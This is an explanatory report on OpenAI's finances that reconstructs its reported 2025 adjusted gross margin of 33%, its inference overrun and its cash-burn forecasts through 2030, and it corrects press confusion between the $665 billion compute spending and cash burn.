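# OpenAI's gross margin and inference costs: the figures reported in February 2026 and what they imply

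## What was reported in February 2026, and what do the terms mean?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does not publish its accounts, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from documents that reporters have seen. *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* (Muppidi and Palazzolo, 2026), published in February 2026 by the technology news site The Information, drew on such documents. It reported that OpenAI's sales had more than tripled in 2025, but the cost of running its models had quadrupled. The share of sales left after direct costs was 33%, below the 46% OpenAI had forecast. The company also expected to use up about $111 billion more cash through 2030 than it had previously forecast. These figures bear on whether any company can sell access to the most advanced AI models for enough to cover the cost of running them and pay for building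 the next ones.

Access to models is nearly all that OpenAI sells. Consumers pay a monthly fee for a better ChatGPT than the free one, and companies pay for staff accounts. Software developers can connect their own programs to the models through an API (application programming interface). OpenAI bills them by the token, a unit of text a few characters long, and counts both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, lists the paid ChatGPT plans as Plus, Pro, Business Standard, Business Premium and Enterprise. A subscription with advertising costs roughly $5 to $8 a month, according to Muppidi (2026), in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts*, a newsletter from The Information. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reported a new plan at $500 a month.

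Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Muppidi put the number of weekly users at 910 million in February 2026 and the paying share at about 5%. Search Engine Land reported OpenAI's own count for that month as over 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reported that by December the company had passed 100 million paying subscribers among 1.2 billion weekly users, or one in twelve. That total includes business plans, so the comparable February figure is about 59 million, or one user in fifteen.

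### From revenue to cash burn

Training is building a model, which a developer does by running large clusters of specialised chips for weeks or months while the model learns from data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. The developer pays for training before the model has earned anything, whereas inference costs grow with use because, as the trade site VKTR explains, they recur every time someone asks a chatbot a question or generates an image.

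To illustrate the accounting terms, suppose a company runs a chatbot, some of its users pay, and it takes in $100 in a year.

| Line in the accounts | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | What the company earned for service it delivered this year |
| Cost of revenue | −$60 | The direct cost of delivering it: $55 of inference, $5 of payment fees and customer support |
| Gross profit | $40 | Revenue minus cost of revenue |
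| Research and development | −$80 | Training new models, and researchers' pay |
| Sales and marketing | −$25 | Advertising, sales staff |
| Administration | −$10 | Offices, lawyers, accountants |
| Operating loss | −$75 | What the business lost before interest, tax and investment gains or losses |
| Pay in shares | +$12 | An expense in the accounts, but no cash left the company |
| Customers' prepayments | +$8 | Cash that came in for next year's service |
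| Equipment | −$15 | Cash that went out now; the expense falls in later years |
| Cash burn | −$70 | The net cash the company used up |

Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, here 40%. It excludes training costs and shows investors whether a typical sale brings in more than it costs to deliver. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, a newsletter post from June 2026, illustrates why this matters with two companies. The first spends more to serve each new customer than the customer pays, so growth only brings it closer to bankruptcy, while the second makes money on each customer and, with enough growth, can eventually cover even very large fixed costs.

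Accounting choices can also easily change gross margin. Suppose $20 of the invented company's inference bill came from free users of its chatbot. Its managers could argue that free use is advertising and book the $20 under marketing. Cost of revenue would fall to $40 and gross margin would rise to 60%, but the operating loss would still be $75 and the cash burn $70. Two gross margins are therefore comparable only if they include the same types of costs.

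Annualized revenue, or run rate, is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and it is also easy to confuse with the revenue earned over a year. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, cited OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, for annualized revenue of more than $20 billion in 2025, or about $1.7 billion in a single month. OpenAI's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $13.1 billion, because monthly sales were below that level for most of the year.

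### The reported figures

Most of The Information's report is behind a paywall. The table below follows a free summary from the AI news site The Decoder, *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, except that the dollar amounts for inference come from Muppidi's newsletter of 24 February.

| Figure | Reported value | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $100 million above OpenAI's forecast |
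| Adjusted gross margin, 2025 | 33% | 40% in 2024; 46% targeted |
| Inference costs, 2025 | Quadrupled, to $8.4 billion | $6.6 billion forecast |
| Gross margin in coming years | 52 to 67% | Earlier goal: 70% by 2029 |
| Revenue forecast, 2026 | $30 billion | |
| Revenue forecast, 2027 | About $62 billion | |
| Revenue forecasts through 2030, overall | About 27% higher than before | |
| Training budget, 2026 | $32 billion | |
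| Training budget, 2027 | About $65 billion | |
| Training costs through 2030 | Nearly $440 billion | |
| Forecast cash burn through 2030 | About $111 billion higher than before | |

OpenAI fell short of its expected gross margin in a year when it beat its revenue forecast, so the cause was higher costs rather than weak demand. According to The Decoder, the company had to buy extra computing capacity at short notice and at higher prices. In both 2026 and 2027, OpenAI planned to spend more on training than it expected in revenue from all its products. Gross margin excludes that spending, so the company could reach 67% and still lose a great deal of money.

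The investor Tunguz cites an OpenAI projection of 48% for 2025, rising to 70% by 2029. The 48% figure is slightly above the 46% target, but the result of 33% fell well short of both.

Successful software companies have gross margins above about 70%, according to The Decoder, and the research group Epoch AI gives 70 to 80% as typical. Margins are this high because supplying a finished program to one more customer costs little beyond some server time and support, so revenue can grow much faster than the cost of delivering it. An investor who sees a 75% gross margin expects about 75 cents of every additional dollar of revenue to be available for research, sales and eventually profit, and will therefore pay a high price for each dollar of revenue. A higher margin also reduces the revenue a company needs to cover its other costs. The invented company spends $115 a year on research, marketing and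 administration, and would need about $288 of revenue to cover that at a 40% gross margin, but only about $164 at 70%.

It is less clear whether this is a fair benchmark for an AI developer. Each answer from a model uses time on an expensive chip, so the cost of delivery rises with usage in a way that it mostly doesn't for accounting software or email. A low gross margin also doesn't doom a business. Epoch AI worked through an estimate with $6 billion of revenue and $4 billion of inference, a margin of around 30%, and judged that "high enough to eventually build a business on." The benchmark matters most for what investors are willing to pay. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI's next funding round could value the company at more than $850 billion, about 65 times its 2025 revenue. That price is hard to justify with a margin of 33%. Investors must be counting on very fast growth and margins like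 those in the forecasts, which, as Muppidi notes, would put OpenAI in the same range as some of the best software companies on the stock market.

### What a reader can check

OpenAI has not released the forecasts. It applied to sell shares to the public in 2026, but CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the filing is confidential, so the regulator can read it but the public cannot. Some of the reported figures can be checked against each other. Ghaffary, writing for Bloomberg and citing an unnamed source, gave a 2030 revenue forecast of more than $280 billion. The Decoder lists the parts of the forecast that The Information saw, which were around $150 billion from consumers, $70 billion from business customers, $47.5 billion from the API and $15 billion from hardware and other new products, for a total of $282.5 billion. Bloomberg and The Information were probably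 both hearing what OpenAI was telling investors, so the match is good evidence that they reported the forecasts correctly, but no evidence that the forecasts will come true.

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion according to its audited accounts, which confirms the February figure. Ed Zitron, a writer known for arguing that AI is a financial bubble, published lines from the accounts in June 2026 after they were leaked to him. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, he says the Financial Times independently verified the documents. The newspaper also ran its own story, which Stan (2026) summarised in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. The forecast of $30 billion for 2026 looks reachable too. The research firm Sacra reports revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, with a run rate of $40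 billion by July. Six months at that rate would bring in another $20 billion, for a total of about $32 billion.

The audited accounts and the figures OpenAI gave investors differ on gross margin. The accounts put cost of revenue at $2.65 billion in 2024 and $7.5 billion in 2025, from which Obsolete calculates gross margins of 28% and 43%. That is a rise of 15 percentage points in a year when the margin OpenAI reported to investors fell by seven.

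The discrepancy most likely arises because the 33% margin is "adjusted". An adjusted figure follows the company's own definition, which may differ from accounting rules and other companies' practice, and OpenAI has not published its definition. (It also uses at least one other measure of its own, a "compute margin", which Fortune (2025) describes as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users.) Part of the definition can be inferred from the figures. An adjusted margin of 33% on $13.1 billion implies direct costs of about $8.8 billion, nearly all of which is the $8.4 billion spent on inference. But $8.4 billion is more than the entire cost of revenue in the audited accounts. If both numbers are right, those accounts must record at least $0.9 billion of inference under another heading. Marketing is a plausible one, since it grew fivefold to $5.73 billion and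 free use of ChatGPT could be classed as promotion, but the lines that Zitron published are not enough to confirm this.

The same calculation for 2024 gives a discrepancy in the opposite direction. A 40% margin on $3.7 billion of revenue implies $2.2 billion of direct costs, about $0.4 billion less than the auditors' figure. OpenAI's adjustments therefore seem to have made 2024 look better and 2025 look worse. Excluding the same item in both years would not produce that pattern, so the reported fall in margin from 40% to 33% may reflect how costs were defined as well as the costs themselves.

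The audited operating loss for 2025 was $20.92 billion, while The Decoder gives cash burn of about $8 billion for the same year. The two figures are compatible because the operating loss includes expenses that used no cash that year, such as pay in shares and bills still unpaid on 31 December. By Zitron's account, OpenAI had $3.64 billion of liabilities to Microsoft alone at the end of 2025.

Some publications added errors when they retold the story. Sacra writes that OpenAI "posted a 33% gross margin" but omits the word "adjusted", so a reader who then sees the audited 43% will think one of the figures must be false. The Decoder correctly reports in its article that inference costs quadrupled in 2025, but its box of key points says they were "set to quadruple by 2025", as if that year were still ahead. Winsome Marketing's site describes computing capacity that OpenAI bought at short notice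 as capacity bought at "emergency prices".

The most widely spread error concerns the $665 billion figure. Muppidi and Palazzolo reported it as what OpenAI would spend on running and training its AI through 2030, before subtracting what customers pay. The body of The Decoder's article describes it the same way, but the box of key points calls it "cumulative cash burn". By 22 February, an AI news site had published *OpenAI's $665 Billion Gamble* (2026), which opens with a "cumulative cash burn forecast" of that size.

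## Is the $665 billion cash burn or spending?

The $665 billion is spending. In February 2026 OpenAI expected to pay that much through 2030 for the computing capacity to train and run its models, with most of the money coming from customers. Only the $111 billion refers to burn. The summary box above The Decoder's article confuses spending with burn, but readers can check this by adding up OpenAI's yearly burn forecasts, which the article also prints.

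### Adding up the forecasts

The yearly figures below are in billions of dollars and come from The Information, as reported by The Decoder. Negative figures are cash used up, and positive figures are cash gained. The totals are sums of the yearly figures.

| Year | Forecast of early 2025 | Forecast of autumn 2025 | Forecast of early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 |
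| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 |
| Total, 2025 to 2029 | −34 | −116 | −226 |
| Total, 2025 to 2030 | +7 | −78 | −187 |
| Total, 2026 to 2029 | −27 | −107 | −218 |
| Total, 2026 to 2030 | +14 | −69 | −179 |

For 2025 to 2030, the autumn forecast adds up to a net burn of $78 billion and the newest one to $187 billion. The difference is $109 billion, compared with a reported rise of $111 billion. Rounding can easily account for the $2 billion gap, because the yearly figures are in whole billions. The burn in the newest forecast totals at most $226 billion, even when the 2030 surplus is left out, which is far below $665 billion.

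The same addition works for the previous revision. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI would burn $115 billion from 2025 through 2029, about $80 billion more than the company had expected. The table gives $116 billion and a rise of $82 billion. The table can also be checked against a different set of documents, obtained by The Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) relayed figures from them that put OpenAI's burn at 57% of revenue in both 2026 and 2027. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) gives that autumn's revenue forecasts as $30 billion for 2026 and $60 billion for 2027. The burn in the table is 57% of forecast revenue for 2026 and 58% for 2027.

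The Information's February report opens by saying that OpenAI would burn "more than twice as much cash through 2030" as it had previously predicted, which also rules out the summary box's reading. A rise from $78 billion to $187 billion is a factor of 2.4. If the burn were $665 billion, the earlier forecast would have been $554 billion and the increase only 20%.

OpenAI could burn much less cash than it spends on computing because it also expects large revenue. In autumn 2025 it forecast about $535 billion of revenue for the five years from 2026 to 2030. The February forecasts were about 27% higher overall, which suggests around $680 billion, slightly more than the $665 billion computing bill. For the company to burn $179 billion over those years, its other costs, such as salaries, marketing, equipment and the share of revenue it owes Microsoft, would have to total about $195 billion. This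 estimate is rough because customers don't always pay in the year the company books the revenue, but the amounts are plausible.

Reporters have also made the opposite mistake and called cash burn "spending". The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026), which drew on Reuters, put OpenAI's 2025 spending at $8 billion, below a target of $9 billion. Those are the 2025 burn figures in the table. OpenAI paid $8.4 billion for inference alone that year, so its total spending must have been far higher. Smith's article correctly distinguishes spending from burn in the mid-2025 forecast, with about $22 billion of spending, $13 billion of sales and a shortfall of $9 billion.

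Operating loss differs from both cash burn and spending. Smith reported that OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028, or roughly three-quarters of that year's revenue. The autumn forecast, which was probably part of the same plan, had 2028 revenue of about $100 billion and a cash burn of $47 billion, about $27 billion less than the operating loss.

Treating the $665 billion of spending as cash burn makes OpenAI's need for outside money look about three and a half times too large. The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026) repeated this error on 27 February, when it reported "cumulative cash outflows of $665 billion". It also matched OpenAI's new $110 billion funding round to the $111 billion, which it called an "additional funding gap". Both of those figures are cash, but the $111 billion is only the increase in OpenAI's forecast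 cash burn. OpenAI expected to burn $218 billion from 2026 to 2029, about twice the size of the round.

### Where the extra burn falls

Most of the increase is in 2028 and 2029. Between the autumn and February forecasts, the projected burn rose by $8 billion for 2026, $22 billion for 2027, and $81 billion for 2028 and 2029 combined. The forecast for 2030 hardly changed and is a surplus of about $40 billion in all three versions.

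But reaching that surplus now requires a much larger improvement in a single year. In early 2025 OpenAI expected to be gaining cash by 2029. In the February forecast it would burn $51 billion in 2029 and gain $39 billion in 2030, an improvement of $90 billion, compared with $46 billion in the autumn forecast. If OpenAI only broke even in 2030, its total burn for the six years would be $226 billion instead of $187 billion.

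The burn forecast also rose, even though OpenAI expected more revenue. A 27% increase on $535 billion adds about $145 billion in revenue over five years. Forecast burn over the same period still rose by $110 billion, so planned payments must have risen by around $255 billion.

### Training and inference

Of the $665 billion, nearly $440 billion was for training, which leaves about $225 billion for running the models. OpenAI therefore planned to spend roughly twice as much on training models as on running them.

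The $665 billion probably covers 2026 to 2030, since The Information's report describes a revenue outlook for "the next five years". Including 2025 would make little difference. Inference cost $8.4 billion that year, and in the autumn OpenAI expected to spend a little over $9 billion on training, which together are less than 3% of the total.

The $225 billion inference forecast can be checked against OpenAI's margin forecasts. Gross margins of 52% to 67% imply direct costs of 33% to 48% of revenue, or about $224 billion to $326 billion on revenue of about $680 billion. The inference forecast is at the bottom of that range, which is roughly what one would expect if the margin improves over time, because 2030 alone brings in about two-fifths of the revenue. But inference would then make up almost all direct costs, so either the margin has to reach the upper sixties early or OpenAI counts some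 costs differently in the two forecasts. The 2026 figures fit more closely. Sacra reports projected inference costs of $14.1 billion, which is 47% of the $30 billion revenue forecast and leaves a margin of 53% before other direct costs.

The projected costs of both inference and training had risen since the autumn. The Decoder reported in September 2025 that inference costs could exceed $150 billion by 2030, and that training might cost $19 billion in 2026. By February, the projections were about $225 billion for inference and $32 billion for training. Fortune (2025) described the $150 billion more broadly, as "computing costs" from 2025 through 2030. The Decoder's narrower description is probably right, since Fortune listed the cost of developing models separately.

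### The $600 billion and the other $665 billion

In the same week as The Information's report, OpenAI was giving investors a lower figure. Ghaffary reported that the company planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, which Reuters' source called "total compute spend". This is the same kind of quantity as the $665 billion and seems to cover the same period, but it is $65 billion smaller. None of the reports explains the difference. Starting the count in 2026 instead of 2025 would account for less than $20 billion of it, and the rest may come from generous rounding, a narrower definition of compute, or an older version of the plan.

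Ghaffary compared the $600 billion with the more than $1.4 trillion that OpenAI had earlier said it was committed to spending on infrastructure. The new total is less than half the old one, but it also covers a shorter period. Smith says the $1.4 trillion covers eight years. Spread evenly, that would be about $875 billion over five years, so the reduction over equal periods is closer to a third. If OpenAI had always meant to spend more in the later years, the reduction is smaller still.

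In June 2026 the $665 billion figure appeared again with a different meaning. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarised another report by The Information on documents that OpenAI had given its shareholders. In those documents, $665 billion was OpenAI's estimate of its purchase commitments to cloud providers at the end of 2025. These commitments are contracts to buy future computing capacity, and the buyer often has to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. The contracts ran to 2030, and most of the amount did not appear on OpenAI's balance sheet.

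There is a good case that the two figures are the same sum. They are identical to the nearest billion, both run to 2030, and both concern computing. The known contracts are also about large enough to account for the sum. Sacra lists $250 billion with Microsoft, about $300 billion with Oracle and $38 billion with Amazon, which total about $588 billion, and OpenAI had smaller suppliers as well. OpenAI may have based its February forecast largely on what it had already agreed to buy.

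But a forecast and a list of contracts should not normally match so exactly. If they did, OpenAI would have already ordered, by the end of 2025, all the computing it planned to pay for in the next five years. Yet in February 2026 it agreed to buy another $100 billion from Amazon over eight years. In addition, the Oracle contract starts in 2027 and lasts roughly five years, so part of it should fall after 2030. It is unclear from the available reports whether the two figures are the same sum or match by coincidence. Either way, the $665 billion is money owed or paid to suppliers before counting any revenue, so it cannot be cash burn.

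The commitments have grown since. Eastmoney's *OpenAI“烧钱”猛如虎* (2026), published in December, put OpenAI's computing commitments through 2030 at about $750 billion. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, attributed the same figure to an estimate the company had made earlier in the year. The Amazon deal would explain most of the increase from $665 billion.

### How the forecast changed during 2026

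OpenAI's February forecast was superseded within months. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported on a presentation that OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that the presentation projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to the end of 2030, and $856 billion for compute and infrastructure. Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on equipment and buildings. Negative free cash flow is close to what reporters mean by cash burn. Stan also cites a May projection of roughly $305 billion for the same five years.

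The table below puts all five forecasts on the same period. The first three totals are sums from the burn table.

| Forecast made in | Net cash flow, 2026 to 2030 | Revenue expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +$14 billion | About $175 billion |
| Autumn 2025 | −$69 billion | About $200 billion |
| February 2026 | −$179 billion | More than $280 billion |
| May 2026 | About −$305 billion | |
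| July 2026 | −$278 billion | $350 billion |

Between February and May, the expected burn rose by about $126 billion, more than the $111 billion that made headlines in February. The July figure, $278 billion, was $27 billion lower than May's but still $99 billion higher than February's. This comparison assumes that the July figure is a net total, with any surplus in 2030 already subtracted. If it counts only the years of burn, the comparable February figure is $218 billion, and the increase shrinks to $60 billion. Some of the difference may also come from definitions, because "cash burn" has no standard meaning and a company can leave out some equipment spending that free cash flow would include.

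Still, the change is probably too large to come only from a different definition, especially as two developments should have reduced the burn. OpenAI had raised its 2030 revenue forecast by about $70 billion. It had also renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in May, which Sacra estimates will cut its revenue-share payments by about $97 billion. The most likely cause of the increase is the computing bill, which at $856 billion was 43% above the $600 billion given to investors in February and 29% above the $665 billion. Stan warns that the July category includes "infrastructure" and the February one may not, so part of this rise could come from the definition. The bill could rise between May and July while the burn fell because, in Stan's account, OpenAI's partners finance much of the construction.

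The most recent revision, from December 2026, covers the first two years. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is 80% above the $25 billion forecast in February. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026*, so reaching $45 billion would take an average of almost $14 billion in each of the other three quarters.

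Over the two years together, however, the forecast burn has barely changed. It was $82 billion in February and is $85 billion now, because the figure for 2027 has dropped from $57 billion to $40 billion. That drop comes from higher expected revenue. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that the company expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, up from $30 billion and $62 billion in the February forecasts. Revenue plus burn roughly measures how much cash a company pays out. By that measure, planned payments have risen from $55 billion to $80 billion for 2026 and from $119 billion to $145 billion for 2027.

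The lower burn for 2027 therefore depends on OpenAI tripling its revenue in a year. If revenue reached only the $62 billion OpenAI forecast in February and payments stayed at the level it now plans, the burn would be about $83 billion. The actual burn would be somewhat lower, since fewer customers would also mean less inference to pay for.

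## Why did the gross margin fall to 33% instead of rising to 46%?

OpenAI missed its 2025 margin target because running its models cost about $1.8 billion more than planned, while revenue was almost exactly as planned. The larger problem seems to have been extra use that brought in almost no extra revenue. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had to rent extra computing capacity at short notice and at high prices. It probably did, but the high prices are unlikely to account for most of the miss.

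### How costs and revenue set the margin

Gross margin is 1 minus the ratio of direct costs to revenue. If costs grow by a factor of c over a year and revenue grows by a factor of r, that ratio changes by a factor of c ÷ r. The new margin is therefore:

new margin = 1 − (1 − old margin) × (c ÷ r)

OpenAI's revenue rose by a factor of 3.54, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025. Its adjusted margins of 40% and 33% imply that direct costs rose by a factor of 3.95, from about $2.2 billion to $8.8 billion. The formula gives 1 − 0.60 × (3.95 ÷ 3.54), or 33%. This is circular, because the costs are calculated from the margins. But The Information separately reported that inference costs had quadrupled, and using 4 instead of 3.95 gives 32%, close to the 33% margin.

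The table shows how much the margin depends on cost growth when revenue grows 3.54 times.

| Growth in direct costs | Direct costs in 2025 | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 times | $6.7 billion | 49% |
| 3.2 times | $7.1 billion | 46% (the target) |
| 3.54 times | $7.9 billion | 40% (same as 2024) |
| 3.95 times | $8.8 billion | 33% (the result) |
| 4.5 times | $10.0 billion | 24% |

OpenAI's costs grew only about 12% more than its revenue, but that took seven points off the margin. To hit the target, costs had to grow a little over threefold, and they grew almost fourfold. They ended up 24% higher than the target allowed, which is not an unusual error for a company growing this fast. Because the margin is so sensitive to cost growth, it could also recover quickly in a later year if costs grew somewhat more slowly than revenue.

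Some of the fall from 40% may come from changes in OpenAI's adjustments, since the margin in the audited accounts rose over the same year. The comparison with the 46% target is more reliable because both figures use OpenAI's own measure for the same year.

### Where the extra money went

On $13.1 billion of revenue, a gross margin of 33% instead of 46% means $1.7 billion more in direct costs. Muppidi reports that OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on inference in 2025, $1.8 billion more than it had forecast that summer. That overrun accounts for the whole gap. Other direct costs come to about $0.4 billion in both the forecast and the result, so they had little effect. The close match between the overrun and the gap also suggests that the 46% target came from the same summer forecast as the $6.6 billion for inference.

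(That $0.4 billion is too small to include the 20% of revenue that Microsoft receives, according to Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, so the adjusted margin probably leaves that payment out.)

OpenAI therefore spent $1.8 billion more than planned on serving its users and earned only $0.1 billion more than planned from them. This can happen because much of the extra use of ChatGPT brings in no extra revenue. Free users, who accounted for nearly half of the inference bill, pay nothing, and subscribers pay a flat monthly fee however much they use it. Developers who use the API pay for each token, so if they had caused most of the extra demand, revenue should have exceeded the forecast by much more.

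In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote that the company's revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more capacity would have brought faster growth. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's capacity, measured by the electricity it can draw, rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, while annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. But the unplanned spending of 2025 only weakly supports her argument, at least in the short term. Some people who arrived as free users may have subscribed later, which would add to 2026 revenue.

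### Buying capacity at short notice

OpenAI told potential investors that demand had exceeded its expectations and that it had to buy more expensive access to servers, according to Muppidi. A developer normally forecasts how much its customers will use and reserves chips in advance. Friar describes commitments "made years in advance" and admits that usage sometimes exceeds capacity. The developer can then let the service slow down, restrict what users can do, take chips away from research, or rent more chips.

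Renting at short notice usually costs more. A customer who signs for several years gives the cloud provider a guaranteed income, and the provider gives a discount in return. A customer who needs chips this week offers no such guarantee and has little room to bargain. (Muppidi calls the more expensive servers "spot instances", but cloud providers usually use that term for spare capacity that they sell at a discount and can take back.)

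None of the reports gives the prices OpenAI paid, but it is still possible to work out how much the higher price could explain. Suppose OpenAI paid the planned $6.6 billion for the capacity it had planned to use and spent the other $1.8 billion on additional capacity. The table splits that $1.8 billion for several assumed prices.

| Assumed short-notice price | Extra computing bought | Part of overrun due to more use | Part due to higher price |
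|---|---|---|---|
| Same as reserved | 27% | $1.8 billion | None |
| 25% higher | 22% | $1.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 50% higher | 18% | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Twice as high | 14% | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |

The higher price accounts for more than half of the overrun only if short-notice capacity cost more than twice as much as reserved capacity. In the 50% case, if the 18% of extra use had brought in 18% more revenue, OpenAI would have had revenue of about $15.4 billion and a margin of around 42%, four points below its target. Its actual margin was 13 points below target, so in this case about nine of those points come from extra use that brought in no extra revenue.

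This estimate would be wrong if some of the reserved capacity arrived late, because OpenAI would then have rented expensive chips to replace cheaper ones, and the price would matter more. That may have happened with Stargate, a $500 billion data center venture that OpenAI announced with Oracle and SoftBank in early 2025, though no report connects Stargate's delays to the 2025 margin. In *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*, Chen relays a report by The Information that the venture was largely dormant more than a year later and that OpenAI was scrambling for capacity elsewhere. But Sacra describes a Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as partly operating by mid-2025, so some construction under that name went ahead.

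At least some of the extra capacity probably came from Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier. The audited accounts that Zitron published attribute $6.05 billion of the $7.5 billion cost of revenue to Microsoft. The remaining $1.5 billion or so, which covers all other suppliers and costs such as payment fees, is less than the overrun. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI may have recorded some inference under other headings.

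### Which products caused the surge?

The best-documented surge came from image generation. OpenAI released ChatGPT's new image generator on 25 March 2025, according to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, and users began turning their photographs into pictures in the style of the animation studio Ghibli. Within three days, OpenAI's chief executive was complaining that the company's GPUs, the chips that run AI models, were overloaded (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*). On 31 March, a million people signed up for ChatGPT within an hour, according to Morris (2025), in *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*.

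On 1 April Altman asked anyone with "GPU capacity in 100k chunks" to call, in a public post quoted by NDTV. He almost certainly meant chips in lots of 100,000, though NDTV took him to mean chips able to handle 100,000 tasks at a time. He also warned that new releases would be late and the service sometimes slow. The post is unusually direct evidence of a company trying to buy capacity at short notice, but it doesn't show whether anyone sold OpenAI any, or at what price.

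OpenAI also borrowed computing capacity from research and slowed some features down, Altman says in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect* (May 2025). Moving a chip from research to serving users should lower the gross margin even if the company rents no new chips, because the chip's cost moves from research and development into cost of revenue.

This may have happened on a larger scale over the year. Friar's figures show that total capacity grew 3.2 times in 2025, from 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts, while inference costs grew fourfold. Either OpenAI used a larger share of its capacity to serve users, or it paid more for each unit of capacity. Muppidi notes that the average price of renting computing power fell during 2025, which makes the first explanation more likely. The comparison is rough because Friar doesn't say whether the capacity figures are yearly averages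 or year-end levels.

The image craze helps explain why costs have grown since 2024, but it doesn't explain the missed forecast well. OpenAI made its $6.6 billion inference forecast in the summer, when it already knew what March and April had cost, so the $1.8 billion overrun must have come mostly from later months. If OpenAI had already spent a third of the $6.6 billion by the summer, the rest of the year cost about 40% more than it expected.

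The evidence for those later months is thinner. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI had better models but could not offer them "because we don't have the capacity". In November the company told Fortune that demand for AI still exceeded the supply of computing. These statements document a shortage but not which product caused it.

Muppidi suggests reasoning models and the video generator Sora as possible causes. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so they need more computing for each answer than earlier models, and Sora needs more than a text chatbot. The timing fits Sora, since OpenAI launched the Sora app at the end of September 2025. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports that OpenAI shut Sora down early in 2026, which is consistent with it having been expensive to run. But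 both explanations are inferences, because nobody has published inference costs by product. OpenAI also let users try costly new features freely before it set limits, according to a person who spoke to Muppidi.

Coding agents, which write and test software on their own, are a less likely cause of the 2025 cost overrun. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* attributes part of OpenAI's growth in the first quarter of 2026 to its coding agent, Codex, but no report names Codex as a cause of the overrun.

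Epoch AI's estimate of a margin around 30% for August to December 2025 cannot show whether the second half of the year was worse than the first. Epoch took public estimates of the inference bill for the whole year and divided the bill in proportion to revenue, which would give about the same margin for any part of 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, also spent more on inference in 2025 than it had projected, which suggests that at least part of the cause was common to both companies.

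### Is the margin recovering?

OpenAI's February 2026 forecast showed the margin recovering that same year. The $14.1 billion of inference planned for 2026, plus a few hundred million dollars of other direct costs, would leave a margin of about 52% on the forecast revenue of $30 billion. That margin is at the bottom of OpenAI's range for coming years. Reaching it would require revenue to grow to 2.3 times its 2025 level while direct costs grew to only about 1.6 times theirs.

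The forecast for 2030 also assumes that direct costs will grow more slowly than revenue, although in 2025 they grew faster. Muppidi reports that OpenAI expects inference to cost roughly $85 billion in 2030 and the gross margin to reach about 67%. If revenue reaches $280 billion, about 21 times its 2025 level, that margin would require direct costs to rise to no more than about 10.5 times their 2025 level.

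Documents that OpenAI gave its shareholders show a margin of 39% for the first quarter of 2026. 龙 reports revenue of $5.7 billion and cost of revenue of $3.5 billion for that quarter, and a margin of 33% for the first quarter of 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* says only that the margin climbed "from 33 to 39 percent". Readers could easily mistake that 33% for the adjusted margin for all of 2025, which was also 33%.

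They are probably different measures. The quarterly documents show an operating loss of $9.3 billion, including more than $2.3 billion of pay in shares. Without the share pay, the loss is about $7 billion, or 122% of revenue, which matches the adjusted operating loss that The Decoder reports for the quarter. So the $9.3 billion is unadjusted, and the $3.5 billion cost of revenue reported with it probably is too. If so, the 39% should be compared with the 43% in the audited accounts, as in the table below.

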